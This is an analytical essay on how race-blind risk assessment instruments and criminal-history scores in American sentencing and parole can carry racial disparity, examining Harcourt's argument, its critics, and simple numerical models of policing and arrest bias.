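# Risk as a Proxy for Race: How Race-Blind Risk Scores Can Reproduce Racial Disparity in Sentencing

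## How risk scores enter sentencing, and what "proxy for race" can mean

A risk assessment instrument is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into an estimate of the chance of a new arrest or conviction. The resulting number or category is the person's risk score. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018) dates the first American use of these instruments, in supervising people after conviction, to 1923. Sentencing judges began receiving scores much later, in a handful of jurisdictions around 2000, according to law professor Erin Collins's *Punishing Risk* (2018). The instruments are race-blind, meaning that neither the designers who build them nor the officials who apply them use race as an input. They rely heavily on prior record, which is the official record of a person's earlier arrests, convictions and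 sentences. Many also use age, work, schooling and family.

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that risk scores can reflect race even when they leave it out, because risk assessment has narrowed to prior criminal record, which is correlated with race. Other scholars have disputed this, and some of the disagreement is over what words mean. "Proxy", "bias" and "disparity" can each refer to several different claims, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on another. Most of that evidence is American and compares Black and White defendants, so it only weakly supports conclusions about other groups and countries.

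### Grids and instruments

Predicted risk enters sentencing in two ways. One is through sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence for the typical case. The Robina Institute's *Criminal History Enhancements Sourcebook* (2015) compares the guideline systems of sixteen states, the District of Columbia and the federal courts. Fourteen of these eighteen systems use a grid with offence severity along one side and criminal history along the other, and the judge finds the recommended sentence in the cell where the two meet. The other four use worksheets that combine severity and criminal history by points or a formula.

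A defendant's place on the criminal history side depends on a criminal history score. Thirteen systems add up points for earlier convictions and related facts, while five sort people into categories by the number and seriousness of their past offences. Kansas, for example, has nine categories, from I (one misdemeanour or no record) to A (three or more felonies against persons). Recommended prison terms in a system's top category are often many times longer than those in its bottom one. Prior record counts against most defendants. In federal courts, for example, 64% of people sentenced in 2014 had at least one criminal history point.

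It is unclear whether a criminal history score counts as risk prediction, because guideline systems have two reasons for punishing repeat offenders more. Past crimes suggest future ones, and many people think a repeat offender is more to blame. The Robina Institute found that only a few systems state which reason they rely on, though their general aims usually stress protecting the public. It also found that most of the formulas did not come from any study of who reoffends. A criminal history score therefore often serves as a risk score at sentencing without having been designed as one. If it turned out to predict badly, a commission could still justify it by blame, but could not justify adding a point for unemployment that way.

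The other route is a separate risk assessment instrument, which informs the judge before sentencing or the officials who later decide on release and supervision. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, describe how it is supposed to fit with punishment for past conduct. Blame sets a range, say five to nine years, and risk determines the sentence within it, say eight years for someone at high risk. Nobody should serve more than the top of the range because of a prediction. A low score can also move a person from prison to another sanction. Because scores that influence parole or early release also affect time behind bars, Skeem and Lowenkamp apply the concern about race to both sentencing and release.

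According to Collins, more than twenty American jurisdictions used some form of risk assessment in sentencing in 2018. The American Law Institute, a lawyers' body whose model codes many states borrow from, had endorsed the practice a year earlier. Pennsylvania's statute, in the version that FindLaw lists as current in January 2025, directs the state's sentencing commission to adopt an instrument to help courts "determine the appropriate sentence". Under the state's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, the tool has a narrower role than that wording suggests. Since July 2020, courts have had to use it in most cases other than drink-driving to identify defendants about whom the judge should get more information. According to the commission's *Risk Assessment* page, the instrument may also help to identify candidates for an alternative sentence.

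To develop Pennsylvania's risk scores, the commission studied 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006 and followed them for three years, according to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*. A defendant in 2025 therefore gets a score that reflects policing and reoffending from roughly two decades earlier. The scores may also have little effect in practice. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which draws on interviews with 23 Pennsylvania judges and other officials, found that judges overwhelmingly ignore the instrument.

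Virginia ties its scores more closely to the sentence. Its courts score many people who face jail or prison for larceny, fraud or drug offences, and recommend some other sanction for those with low scores. In fiscal year 2025, 49% of 4,225 people received that recommendation. Virginia uses a second instrument for sexual offences, in which a high score raises the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Risk scores can therefore shorten or lengthen sentences. If Black defendants tended to score higher, fewer of them would avoid jail or prison through the first instrument, and more would get longer sentences through the second.

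### One scoresheet

Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, or PCRA. Much of the later argument about race depends on it, and its scoring is public. An officer takes 15 to 30 minutes to complete it, soon after a person starts supervision. The original version had 15 scored items and, according to *Removal of Non-scored Items from the Post Conviction Risk Assessment Instrument*, another 15 unscored ones. In Skeem and Lowenkamp's list, the scored items add up to 18 points.

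| Domain | Items | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | Number of prior arrests (0 to 3 points); young age (0 to 2); violations under supervision, a varied pattern of offending, trouble while in an institution, a violent offence (1 each) | 9 |
| Employment and education | Highest grade completed; unstable recent work; current unemployment | 3 |
| Social networks | Family problems; being unmarried; lack of social support | 3 |
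| Substance abuse | Recent alcohol problems; recent drug problems | 2 |
| Attitudes | Low motivation to change | 1 |

A hypothetical man of 24 has four earlier arrests, three for drug possession and one for robbery, and once violated his probation. He gets 2 points for having three to six arrests, 2 for being under 26, and 1 each for the probation violation, the violent offence and having arrests for more than one type of crime. That makes 7 points before the officer considers his job, family or drinking. A man of 45 with no record gets no points from the same domain.

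Half of the PCRA's 18 possible points come from the "criminal history" domain, but 2 of those 9 points are for age. Saying that half of the PCRA is criminal history therefore overstates the weight of a person's record, which can supply at most 7 points. The sheet also counts arrests rather than convictions. The Administrative Office explains that arrest data are easier to get and more complete, and that an arrest comes closer to the actual conduct, before plea negotiations have reshaped the case. Under this rule, an arrest adds to the count whether the charges are dropped or lead to a conviction.

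The total score places a person in one of four categories, from low to high. A revised version, PCRA 2.0, adds ten scored items on violence, but the category for general reoffending still depends on the same five domains.

The Administrative Office built these tools to help officers decide whom to supervise most closely and which problems treatment should address. It states that it has not fully examined their use for sentencing. Christopher Lowenkamp, who developed the PCRA and co-wrote the 2016 study, advises against using it for sentencing or release decisions without research on those uses first. Collins argues that every sentencing use of these instruments is "off-label", like prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved to treat, because their designers meant them to guide how officials carry out a punishment, not how much punishment a person should get. Her objection is strongest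 for tools that judges have borrowed from corrections. It is weaker for Pennsylvania's and Virginia's instruments, which state commissions developed for sentencing, though her complaint about what risk scores measure applies to those too.

### What the scores predict

Researchers cannot observe offending directly, so they build risk instruments using records of arrests or convictions. They take a large set of past cases, look up who had a new arrest or conviction within some period, and give the most points to the facts that best separated those people from the rest. For the PCRA, the Administrative Office did this with 51,428 people on federal supervision, using new arrests as the outcome, and checked the result on further samples. As Collins notes, these instruments commonly predict an offence of unspecified severity, so a high score may mean a high chance of an arrest for something minor.

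If we ignore arrests of innocent people, the chance of a new arrest is the chance of offending multiplied by the chance that an offender gets caught. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence, and that police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The records will show 20 arrests per 100 people in the first and 10 in the second. An instrument fitted to those records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although both groups offend at the same rate. This error is called label bias, which means that the recorded outcome, arrest, differs systematically from the outcome that matters, offending. Removing neighbourhood from the scoresheet would not fix the error if the instrument still counted prior arrests that came from the same policing.

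Criminologists distinguish two sources of racial difference in criminal records: differential selection, which comes from how police, prosecutors and courts act, and differential participation, which comes from unequal rates of offending. The 24-year-old's case shows how selection can affect a score. If he had lived where police seldom made arrests for drug possession, the same conduct might have led to one arrest instead of four. He would then lose one point for the number of arrests and another for the varied pattern, lowering his score from 7 to 5.

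Skeem and Lowenkamp attribute group differences in risk to long-standing inequality in neighbourhoods, schooling, work and social networks, some of which contributes to offending. Differences in participation therefore do not imply that race itself causes crime. They also say that the relative contributions of participation and selection are hotly debated and vary with the type of crime and the stage of the process. Because police have far more discretion over drug arrests than over arrests for violence, Skeem and Lowenkamp prefer to test instruments against arrests for violent offences.

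### Bias and impact

An instrument has predictive bias if the same score corresponds to different rearrest rates in different groups. It has disparate impact if its use burdens one group more than another, regardless of intent. Psychologists who study educational and employment tests have long distinguished the two, and Skeem and Lowenkamp applied the distinction to risk scores.

Predictive bias and unequal imprisonment can each occur without the other, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a court scores 1,000 Black and 1,000 White defendants as high or low risk. In both groups, 40% of those with high scores and 10% of those with low scores are rearrested within two years, so the scores have no predictive bias. But 500 Black defendants score high and only 250 White defendants do. If the judge imprisons everyone with a high score, twice as many Black defendants as White defendants go to prison.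 Suppose instead that 300 people in each group score high, and that 50% of the high-scoring White defendants are rearrested but only 30% of the high-scoring Black defendants. The judge then imprisons equal numbers from each group, but the scores are badly biased, because a high score overstates Black defendants' risk of rearrest relative to that of White defendants.

To test for predictive bias, researchers usually fit a line relating scores to outcomes (or a curve, for a yes-or-no outcome such as arrest) and check whether separate lines for each group would fit better. This is a sound way to test whether the same score predicts the same likelihood of arrest in each group. It cannot by itself show that the score predicts the same likelihood of offending, because if police arrest one group more readily, that group's scores and arrest rates can both rise and the lines can still coincide.

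Disparate impact needs a different kind of evidence. Skeem and Lowenkamp observe that it depends on which decision a score informs, how much weight the score gets, and what practice it replaces. Judges who don't use a risk instrument still see the defendant's record, often through a guideline grid, so a risk score should seldom be compared with sentencing that ignores prior record.

### Three meanings of "proxy"

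The Robina Institute describes prior convictions as a proxy for the risk of future offending, an uncontroversial claim. The further claim that prior record, employment, or address is a proxy for race is more controversial, and it can mean at least three things.

"Proxy for race" can mean a factor chosen to disguise discrimination. Someone wants to treat Black defendants worse, cannot use race openly, and picks a factor that tracks it. Proving this would take evidence of motive, such as what legislators or designers said and knew when they chose the factor. A racial gap in scores, however wide, would not be enough. Skeem and Lowenkamp remark that it is rarely clear that anyone meant factors like criminal history to camouflage discrimination.

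"Proxy for race" can mean a statistical stand-in, a factor that predicts arrest partly because it is correlated with race, which is itself correlated with arrest. Motive is irrelevant in this sense. An analyst can check for such a proxy by fitting the model with and without race and measuring how much the factor's weight falls when race is included. Skeem and Lowenkamp use a much stricter definition, taken from Kraemer and colleagues, under which prior record is a proxy for race only if race alone predicts arrest better than prior record does and better than the two combined. Prior record usually predicts arrest far more strongly than race does, so it almost certainly won't count as a proxy under this definition. Their alternative term is "mediator", a factor that lies between race and an outcome and accounts for some of the association between them. But a fifth of a factor's predictive weight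 could come from race and their test could still classify it as a mediator, so the test can rule out a pure stand-in but not a partial one.

Finally, "proxy" can mean a carrier. Prior record may predict new arrests for reasons unrelated to race, with equal accuracy for everyone, and still bring racial disparity into sentences because Black defendants have longer records on average. Adding race to the model and checking whether the weights change tells an analyst little about this effect, which depends on how much the groups differ on the factor and how much the factor affects punishment. A mediator between race and arrest can easily be a carrier, because by definition the groups differ on it and it predicts arrest. Skeem and Lowenkamp reply to Harcourt that criminal history is a mediator and not a proxy, but this answers him only if he meant a stand-in. Harcourt wrote that criminal history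 "has become a proxy for race", and the words "has become" make this a claim about how prediction changed over time.

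## Harcourt's argument and the history of parole prediction

Harcourt's opponents in this debate were reformers who shared his wish for smaller prisons. They proposed using risk scores to pick out low-risk prisoners for early release, which would also protect officials from political backlash if someone they released committed a crime. Harcourt (2010), in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, argued that the plan would make prisons more racially unequal. He restated the case five years later in a second essay titled *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2015), after Eric Holder, the former Attorney General, had called on the U.S. Sentencing Commission to hold hearings on risk assessment. The argument has four steps:

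1. Risk has collapsed into prior record.
2. Prior record has become a proxy for race.
3. Using risk tools will therefore worsen the racial imbalance in prisons, even if officials use them only to let people out.
4. The way to shrink prisons is to send fewer people there, because new admissions did more than long sentences to fill them.

Using risk scores to decide whom to release can increase the Black share of a prison's population. Suppose a prison holds 500 Black and 500 White prisoners, and 125 of the Black prisoners and 200 of the White prisoners have low risk scores. If the state releases 200 of the low-scoring prisoners at random, about 77 will be Black and 123 White, and the Black share of the prison will rise from 50% to 53%. If it instead chose 200 at random from the whole prison, the Black share would stay at about 50%.

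Harcourt's complaint is about the Black share of the prison population. Someone who cared more about the number of Black people in prison might welcome the same release, since it sends 77 of them home. The comparison with a random draw also favors Harcourt's argument, because a parole board without a score still reads the prisoner's file. If the board gives old convictions more weight than the score does, introducing the score would reduce the disparity. Both essays nevertheless say the disparity will "unquestionably" worsen.

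Harcourt bases this argument on prior record, not on where people live. Neighbourhood appears in his historical work as a factor that prediction tools stopped using.

Harcourt grants that risk tools protect politicians and let decision-makers avoid responsibility for a release, which is a political advantage in a country where being tough on crime wins votes. He thinks the harm to racial justice outweighs this advantage. Marquette University Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the 2010 essay, shares his doubts about early release but finds reliance on criminal history much less pernicious than open reliance on race. It adds that, race aside, a more precise estimate of risk does not explain why a state should release anyone who poses any risk at all.

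### Parole by points in Illinois

Saying that risk has "collapsed" into prior record implies that it was once broader. Harcourt (2003) traces the history in an earlier essay, *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*. In the early twentieth century, American reformers wanted punishment to fit the person as well as the crime. States turned to indeterminate sentences, under which a judge imposed a wide range of years and a parole board decided when the prisoner would leave. By 1970 every state and the federal government had such a system.

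Parole boards therefore had to judge who would behave after release, and at first they judged badly. In Illinois in the mid-1920s, a supervisor and three assistants handled parole for more than 7,000 prisoners. They often spent two or three minutes with a man and read little beyond the prosecutor's statement and a summary of the case.

In 1927 the chairman of the Illinois parole board invited a team of researchers to study the parole system. One of them, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, took 1,000 consecutive cases from each of the state's three main prisons for men, working backwards from the end of 1924. He used 22 factors to compare the men who had violated parole with those who had not. The factors included prior record, the father's nationality, broken homes, work history, mental age, type of neighbourhood and "social type", whose categories included hobo, gangster,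 farm boy and ne'er-do-well.

Burgess then built a score from 21 factors. A man got one point for each factor that placed him in a group with a better-than-average parole record. Of the men with 16 to 21 points, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of those with 2 to 4 points.

That enormous spread probably overstates the score's accuracy. Burgess tested the score on the same 3,000 men he had used to build it, so some of its success would have come from chance patterns that would not recur in a new group. Some of his categories also had very different violation rates at different prisons. The rate for men classed as drug addicts was 83.3% at Joliet and 4.3% at Pontiac, while for recent immigrants it was 4.0% at Joliet and 36.8% at Pontiac. Either some of these groups were tiny or the labels meant different things in different prisons.

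Illinois adopted the method anyway in 1932. A law passed the next year funded sociologists and actuaries, who prepared a report on each prisoner's chances on parole before the board decided. As late as 1961, only one other state used statistical prediction in parole decisions.

Burgess's sample included 569 Black men, but Harcourt found no violation rates for them in the report. Burgess did compare nationalities, and found the fewest violations among recent immigrant groups, such as Italians, Poles and Lithuanians, and the most among the Irish, British and Germans.

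### How far risk narrowed

Statistical parole prediction spread in the 1970s, using far fewer factors than before. The U.S. Parole Commission used the Salient Factor Score, which had nine factors in a version introduced in 1973 and later seven. The seven were prior convictions, prior incarcerations, age at first commitment, earlier parole revocations, whether the offence involved car theft or cheques, drug history and employment history. Four of these describe a person's past dealings with the courts and prisons. None covers neighbourhood, family background or personality type, which earlier instruments had included.

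California's first such instrument, the Base Expectancy Score, had only four factors: prior commitments, type of offence, number of escapes and race. Harcourt traces the explicit use of race in parole prediction from the 1930s to the 1970s. California's score fits this first step of his argument but complicates the second, because it already used only a few factors, most of them about crime and custody, while still counting race openly. A score that includes race doesn't need a proxy for it. If prior record "became" a proxy in parole scores, it did so when designers removed race and kept the record.

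Sentencing guidelines narrowed for different reasons. When the U.S. Sentencing Commission drafted the federal guidelines in the 1980s, one commissioner proposed a scale of culpability that included the square roots and cube roots of property values. The Commission found it unworkable and eventually settled on a grid of criminal history categories and 43 offence levels. It also declared many personal facts irrelevant, or ordinarily irrelevant, to departing from the grid, including education, employment, family ties and socio-economic status.

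Harcourt sees the guidelines as a continuation of the parole tools, and the Commission did consult the Salient Factor Score when it designed the criminal history categories. But its main statistical work, which included a detailed study of about 10,500 cases, estimated how judges had been sentencing people. The Commission then raised or lowered the results for policy reasons. Much of the narrowing came from a wish for simple rules that treated similar defendants alike, which did not require finding that employment or family had no predictive value.

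The trend towards fewer factors then partly reversed. In *History, Race, and Prediction*, a review of Harcourt's 2007 book *Against Prediction*, Gross (2008) points out that the most popular instrument of the 2000s, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), had gone back to many factors. Eight states used it, along with jurisdictions in Canada and the United Kingdom. Harcourt knew that the LSI-R used many factors, and explained this partly by saying that officials also used it for other purposes. The federal PCRA is broad too, since at most 7 of its 18 points can come from a person's record.

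So the first step holds for guideline grids and roughly holds for the parole scores of the 1970s. "Collapsed" is too strong a word for the separate instruments in use by 2010. A weaker version might still be true of them, but counting the items on a scoresheet isn't enough to test it, because a tool with fifteen items can still rank people mainly by their records if the other items seldom change anyone's position.

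### Whether records came to track race

Prison statistics give the second step some support. According to Harcourt, Black people made up 23.1% of new admissions to state prisons in 1926, 45.8% in 1982, 51.8% in 1991 and 47% in 1997. They were about 13% of the population at the end of the century. Every admission adds a conviction and a prison term to someone's record, so differences between Black and White people's records very likely grew. Prior record would then carry disparity, even if it is also a mediator, as Skeem and Lowenkamp hold.

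The same figures count against the view that prediction caused the disparity. The Black share of admissions was already rising steadily when Illinois was almost the only state with a parole score, and it had nearly doubled by 1982, before the federal guidelines existed. In 2003 Harcourt only asked whether better prediction had contributed to the imbalance, and he listed rival explanations, including the war on drugs.

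### Eugenics and the idea of a criminal type

*Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) also traces risk assessment, including the early parole scores, to the belief that most crime comes from an inferior class of people, defective from birth. On this view, a parole board had to separate "normals", who had offended in a moment of weakness, from people beyond reform. The second group could serve decades for a minor crime. Keeping them locked up would also stop them from having children, which made confinement an alternative to sterilisation.

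Eleanor and Sheldon Glueck, who led early research on crime prediction at Harvard, were unusually open about this. They wanted special tribunals that could identify irredeemable people and imprison them for life, outside ordinary criminal procedure. The argument is harder to make about Burgess, because he belonged to a school of sociology famous for stressing the social causes of crime. Stevenson and Cox argue that he also held beliefs about inborn defects, and that his instrument borrowed eugenic concepts and language. They admit that most early writing on risk assessment did not declare a eugenic purpose, so they rely on indirect evidence from the vocabulary of the early studies, the tools' intended purpose and their inventors' beliefs.

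This history matters mainly for how people interpret a score. It doesn't establish whether a modern score is accurate or fair, and Stevenson and Cox say that tainted origins do not automatically condemn the tools. A 45% chance of arrest within a year could reflect a person's character or his situation. Stevenson and Cox give the example of a starving person left alone with somebody else's sandwich. The risk of theft is high, but the sensible response is to feed him. A long prior record is ambiguous in the same way, and a judge who takes it as evidence of the defendant's character will find prison easier to justify.

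Gross thinks Harcourt underrated the racial side of this history. In *Against Prediction*, Harcourt argues that the problem with racial profiling is the profiling, not race. Gross replies that the two developed together. Burgess, for instance, also worked with Robert Park, a leading sociologist of race relations, and most early parole models included race. Harcourt's emphasis later changed. In 2007 he described prior record as a proxy for future offending, and in 2010 he called it a proxy for race.

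Gross also provides evidence about parole decisions made without risk scores. In Alabama in 1940, nearly twice as many Black as White prisoners won parole. White employers had written to the board asking for farm hands and servants, and the board granted their requests. Race openly influenced these decisions, so a high release rate for Black prisoners does not necessarily mean that a board is treating them fairly.

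### The mental hospital comparison

In *Reducing Mass Incarceration*, Harcourt (2011) uses mental hospitals as evidence that prediction can worsen disparity while an institution is shrinking. The number of patients in state and county hospitals fell by 59.3% between 1965 and 1975, a process that he says relied heavily on predictions of dangerousness. Meanwhile, the non-white share of people admitted rose from 18.3% in 1968 to 31.7% in 1978. The figures come from a 1984 study by Henry Steadman, John Monahan and colleagues, who sampled 2,376 men admitted to mental hospitals in six states, along with 3,897 male prisoners.

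The record Harcourt calls "damning" is weak evidence for his claim. In the same study, the non-white share of men admitted to prison also rose, from 42.4% to 47.7%, although prisons were not emptying in those years. Part of the change in hospitals may therefore reflect a wider trend. The increase in hospitals was still much larger, at 13.4 percentage points compared with 5.3, and something specific to hospitals probably explains the difference.

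Selection for dangerousness is one possible reason hospital admissions became less White. Another is the movement of older patients into nursing homes, which federal funding encouraged and which Harcourt also discusses. If those patients were disproportionately White, their move would have had the same effect on admissions without any prediction of dangerousness. The figures also describe who entered the hospitals, while the proposal Harcourt was attacking concerned who should leave prison. And a psychiatrist's opinion that someone is dangerous may work quite differently from a score with fixed points. The comparison gives reformers a good reason to track race when they release people by risk, but it can't show that risk scores would have the same effect.

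### The ratchet effect

*Against Prediction* explains more precisely how prediction might increase disparity over time. Harcourt describes a "ratchet effect", a growing gap between a group's share of offenders and its share of people arrested or punished. He developed the idea mainly for police searches, where the effect is easiest to see.

In an invented example, a minority makes up 20% of drivers, and 12% of its members carry drugs. The majority makes up the other 80%, and 8% of its members carry drugs. The minority therefore accounts for 27% of offenders. Police make 1,000 searches a year and arrest everyone they catch. In the first year, they search each group in proportion to its size. After that, they divide searches according to each group's share of the previous year's arrests.

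| Year | Searches: minority / majority | Arrests: minority / majority | Minority share of arrests | Minority share of offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 / 800 | 24 / 64 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 273 / 727 | 33 / 58 | 36% | 27% |
| 3 | 360 / 640 | 43 / 51 | 46% | 27% |

In the fourth year, most of the people arrested would belong to the minority, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. The police have mistaken their own arrests for evidence of who offends, and acted on it. The rise in total arrests from 88 to 91 to 94 also encourages them to continue.

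The example depends on the number of searches being fixed, drivers not reacting to them, and the two groups offending at different rates. If both groups offended at 10%, each group's share of arrests would equal its share of searches, so an unfair division of searches in the first year would persist but not grow.

The law professor and statistician Katherine Barnes (2008) challenges these assumptions in *Against Judgment*, a review of the book. She argues that rational drivers in the minority would notice the extra searches and carry drugs less often, so police would find less and shift their attention back. According to Barnes, Harcourt conceded in a later essay that the ratchet effect is not consistent with rational behaviour. How much this objection weakens Harcourt's argument depends on whether people who carry drugs keep track of search rates.

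Barnes also objects that the ratchet requires police to be careless with their data. In the example, anyone who divided arrests by searches would get 12% for the minority and 8% for the majority every year, and could work out that the minority's share of offenders was still 27%. Barnes suggests that police collect better data by making random stops on some days. Nearly all drivers speed, so police could lawfully stop almost anyone. They could use a weighted coin to choose which drivers to stop, then ask for consent to search.

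This would correct the false impression that the minority's share of offenders is growing, but it would not necessarily reduce the disparity in arrests. If drivers never reacted, a department that knew the true rates and wanted to maximize arrests would use all 1,000 searches on the minority. The resulting disparity would be worse than the one the ratchet produced in its first three years.

Sentencing differs from traffic stops because courts don't go out looking for offenders. A ratchet can operate in sentencing only if a high score makes a later arrest more likely, or at least raises the next score. Harcourt expects risk tools to have this kind of effect on everyone in the higher-risk categories, whatever their race, by damaging their work, schooling and family life.

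The PCRA shows how that could happen. Someone who loses a job by going to prison gets a point for unemployment afterwards. Someone with a high score may get closer supervision, which gives officers more chances to notice a violation, and a violation adds another point. If Black defendants start with higher scores, more of them will enter this loop. The strength of the loop depends on how much prison and supervision change people's later scores, which an example about traffic stops doesn't measure.

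### Profiling and the crime rate

Harcourt's other main argument in the book is that profiling may increase crime. He was responding to a model by the economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd, in which police search whichever drivers are most likely to be carrying contraband. Those drivers react by carrying it less often, until searches of every group succeed at the same rate. In the model, equal success rates mean police are efficient, and a lower success rate for minority drivers is a sign of prejudice.

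Harcourt answered that police exist to reduce crime, and that successful searches are a poor measure of whether they do. With a fixed number of searches, searching one group more means searching the other less. The effect on crime then depends on each group's elasticity, which is the percentage change in its offending for each 1% change in policing.

Suppose the same two groups make up a population of 100,000 drivers, 8,800 of whom carry drugs. Police double the minority's share of searches from 20% to 40%, so the majority's share falls from 80% to 60%. Minority drivers in this example have few other ways to earn money, so their rate of offending drops only from 12% to 11%. Majority drivers notice that they are less likely to be searched, and their rate rises from 8% to 8.5%. The minority now has 200 fewer offenders and the majority has 400 more, so the total has risen to 9,000. But the success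 rate of searches has also risen, from 8.8% to 9.5%, so a department that watched only that rate would think the policy was working.

A different guess about elasticity reverses the result. If the minority reacted as strongly as the majority, its offending rate would fall to 9% and the total number of offenders to 8,600.

Nobody knows which guess is closer. In *Harcourt contra divinationem*, a largely admiring review, Shalizi treats Harcourt's result as a proof within its model and concludes that there is no reason to think profiling helps in any controversial case. That is a fair reply to people who assume it does, but the same ignorance means there is no general reason to think profiling increases crime. Harcourt has removed a justification for profiling without showing that it does harm. Barnes accepts that elasticities matter but draws the milder conclusion that police have been pursuing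 the wrong goal and could pursue a better one if they measured how each group responds.

Harcourt's two arguments are in some tension, because the ratchet works best when people ignore policing, while the elasticity argument depends on at least some of them reacting to it. Both can be true if minority offenders hardly react and majority offenders do. The minority's share of arrests then keeps growing while its share of offenders shrinks.

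The elasticity argument also has little bearing on race at sentencing, since it concerns the total amount of crime. It is relevant, however, to whether basing punishment on prior record reduces crime. Longer sentences for people with long records may deter some of them, but if courts offset those sentences with lighter ones for first offenders, some people without records may become more willing to offend. The net effect would depend on how strongly each group responds to expected punishment, which is as uncertain as how drivers respond to searches.

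In *Against Prediction*, Harcourt concluded that police should choose whom to search at random and that officials should stop predicting dangerousness after conviction. He did not want to go back to the intuitions of police officers and parole boards. Shalizi notes with approval that outsiders can at least inspect and criticise a statistical prediction, which they can't do with a hunch.

Barnes considers complete randomisation impossible, because someone still has to decide which roads to patrol and which crimes to take seriously. It would also face constitutional objections, since American police need some level of suspicion or consent to search a person, and the Supreme Court has been hostile to arbitrary punishment. Barnes's compromise, random stops on some days and profiling on others, avoids many of these problems, but she acknowledges that it might not work outside traffic policing.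 It relies on almost every driver breaking the speed limit, which lets police sample from nearly all drivers. A sentencing court, by contrast, sees only people whom police have arrested and prosecutors have convicted.

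## Formal models: how race enters a score that omits it

Harcourt's ratchet needs several rounds of policing to build up, but race can enter a race-blind score in a single round, and in more than one way. Models with invented numbers help separate these ways because the modeller decides who offends and who gets caught, which nobody can fully observe in real life. These models can't show how large any of the effects is in practice.

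### Unequal chances of arrest

Suppose everyone in two groups commits four offences, but each offence has a 10% chance of leading to an arrest in the first group and a 20% chance in the second. The chance of escaping arrest all four times is 0.9⁴, or 66%, in the first group and 0.8⁴, or 41%, in the second. So 34% of the first group and 59% of the second have a prior arrest.

Everyone then commits two further offences. By the same arithmetic, 19% of the first group and 36% of the second have a new arrest. An analyst who doesn't know who belongs to which group pools the records:

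| | People | With a new arrest | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior arrest | 934 | 278 | 30% |
| No prior arrest | 1,066 | 272 | 26% |

In the pooled data, a prior arrest predicts a new one only because it is a proxy for group membership. People in the first group have a 19% chance of a new arrest and people in the second have a 36% chance, whether or not they have a record. Of people with a prior arrest, 63% belong to the second group, compared with 38% of people without one. A judge who imprisoned everyone with a prior arrest would send 59% of the second group to prison and 34% of the first, although everyone had behaved identically.

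The usual test for predictive bias would find bias in the wrong direction here. Among people with the same score, those in the second group have more new arrests, so an analyst would conclude that the score is too lenient towards the group that police arrest more readily.

The model assumes unequal policing, but prejudice need not be the cause. The second group might live in areas where police concentrate patrols because residents call them more often.

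People differ in how much they offend. Suppose half of each group are occasional offenders, who commit two offences in the first period and one in the second, while the other half are frequent offenders, who commit six and then three. The two groups still offend equally on average, and the chance of arrest per offence is still 0.10 for the first group and 0.20 for the second. Now 33% of the first group and 55% of the second have a prior arrest.

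| Group | Prior arrest | Share with a new arrest | Share who are frequent offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (chance 0.10) | No | 17% | 40% |
| First (chance 0.10) | Yes | 22% | 71% |
| Second (chance 0.20) | No | 28% | 29% |
| Second (chance 0.20) | Yes | 39% | 67% |

In both groups, people with a prior arrest are much more likely to be frequent offenders, so the record is now real evidence about behaviour. But it also reflects policing, because a frequent offender has a 47% chance of a record in the first group and a 74% chance in the second. How much a prior record reflects offending or policing depends on how much individuals differ in their offending and how much the groups differ in their chance of arrest.

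Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated the size of this effect in a sample of 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. They calculated each person's score on four scales, three of them designed for pretrial decisions. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people of similar age, sex and arrest record. They then used national surveys to estimate how many offences had not led to an arrest, and added simulated offences to people's records to match. Black people scored 4.5 to 11.0 points higher than White people with similar estimated offending. This larger gap depends on the survey estimates, which may not fit Harris County, and on the rules for assigning the missing offences to individuals.

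Biased policing can raise or lower the risk scores of the group it targets. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that the result can depend on how analysts treat people whom police never searched. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 pedestrians. In each group, 100 people look very suspicious, and 40 of them carry contraband. Another 100 look slightly suspicious, and 20 of them carry contraband. Police search only the very suspicious people in the first group but all 200 in the second. Searches succeed 40% of the time in the first group and 30% in the second, so a model fitted only to searches would rate the over-searched group as safer. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal".

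Now suppose the analyst counts everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing. The rates become 4% and 6%, and the over-searched group looks more dangerous. Risk instruments resemble this second case, because their designers count anyone without a new arrest as not having reoffended.

A score that adds up many recorded facts can magnify a difference in policing. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) models a pretrial tool that flags people as high risk for violence when enough of ten risk factors, such as earlier arrests, appear in their files. The model compares two groups, one more heavily policed than the other. In both, 3% of people are later arrested for violence, and the tool flags 62.4% of them. Among people who are not later arrested for violence, each factor appears in 35% of files in the heavily policed group and 15% in the other, because of the difference in policing.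 The tool wrongly flags 14.8% of these people in the heavily policed group and 1.1% in the other. Each factor is little more than twice as common in the heavily policed group, but false alarms are about thirteen times as common because a flag requires several factors together.

In this model, a flag is correct 64% of the time in the lightly policed group and 11% of the time in the heavily policed group. The score overstates the heavily policed group's risk of arrest, unlike in the first example, where it did the opposite, because policing here inflates only the record and the rate of later arrests is the same in both groups. Something similar could happen with an instrument that counts drug arrests but predicts violent ones. Testing it against violent arrests, as Skeem and Lowenkamp prefer, would not remove the drug arrests from the score, but it could reveal the problem.

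Pollanen's numbers depend on the assumption that people who go on to commit violence have equally long records in both groups. Those records may differ, since police who record more about harmless people probably record more about dangerous ones too. When Pollanen allows for a modest difference of this kind, the gap in the accuracy of a flag shrinks from about sixfold to about fivefold. The model fits data from COMPAS, a commercial instrument used in many American courts, in which Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as White defendants and 2.9 times the rate of false alarms for violence. But real differences in behaviour could also produce that pattern.

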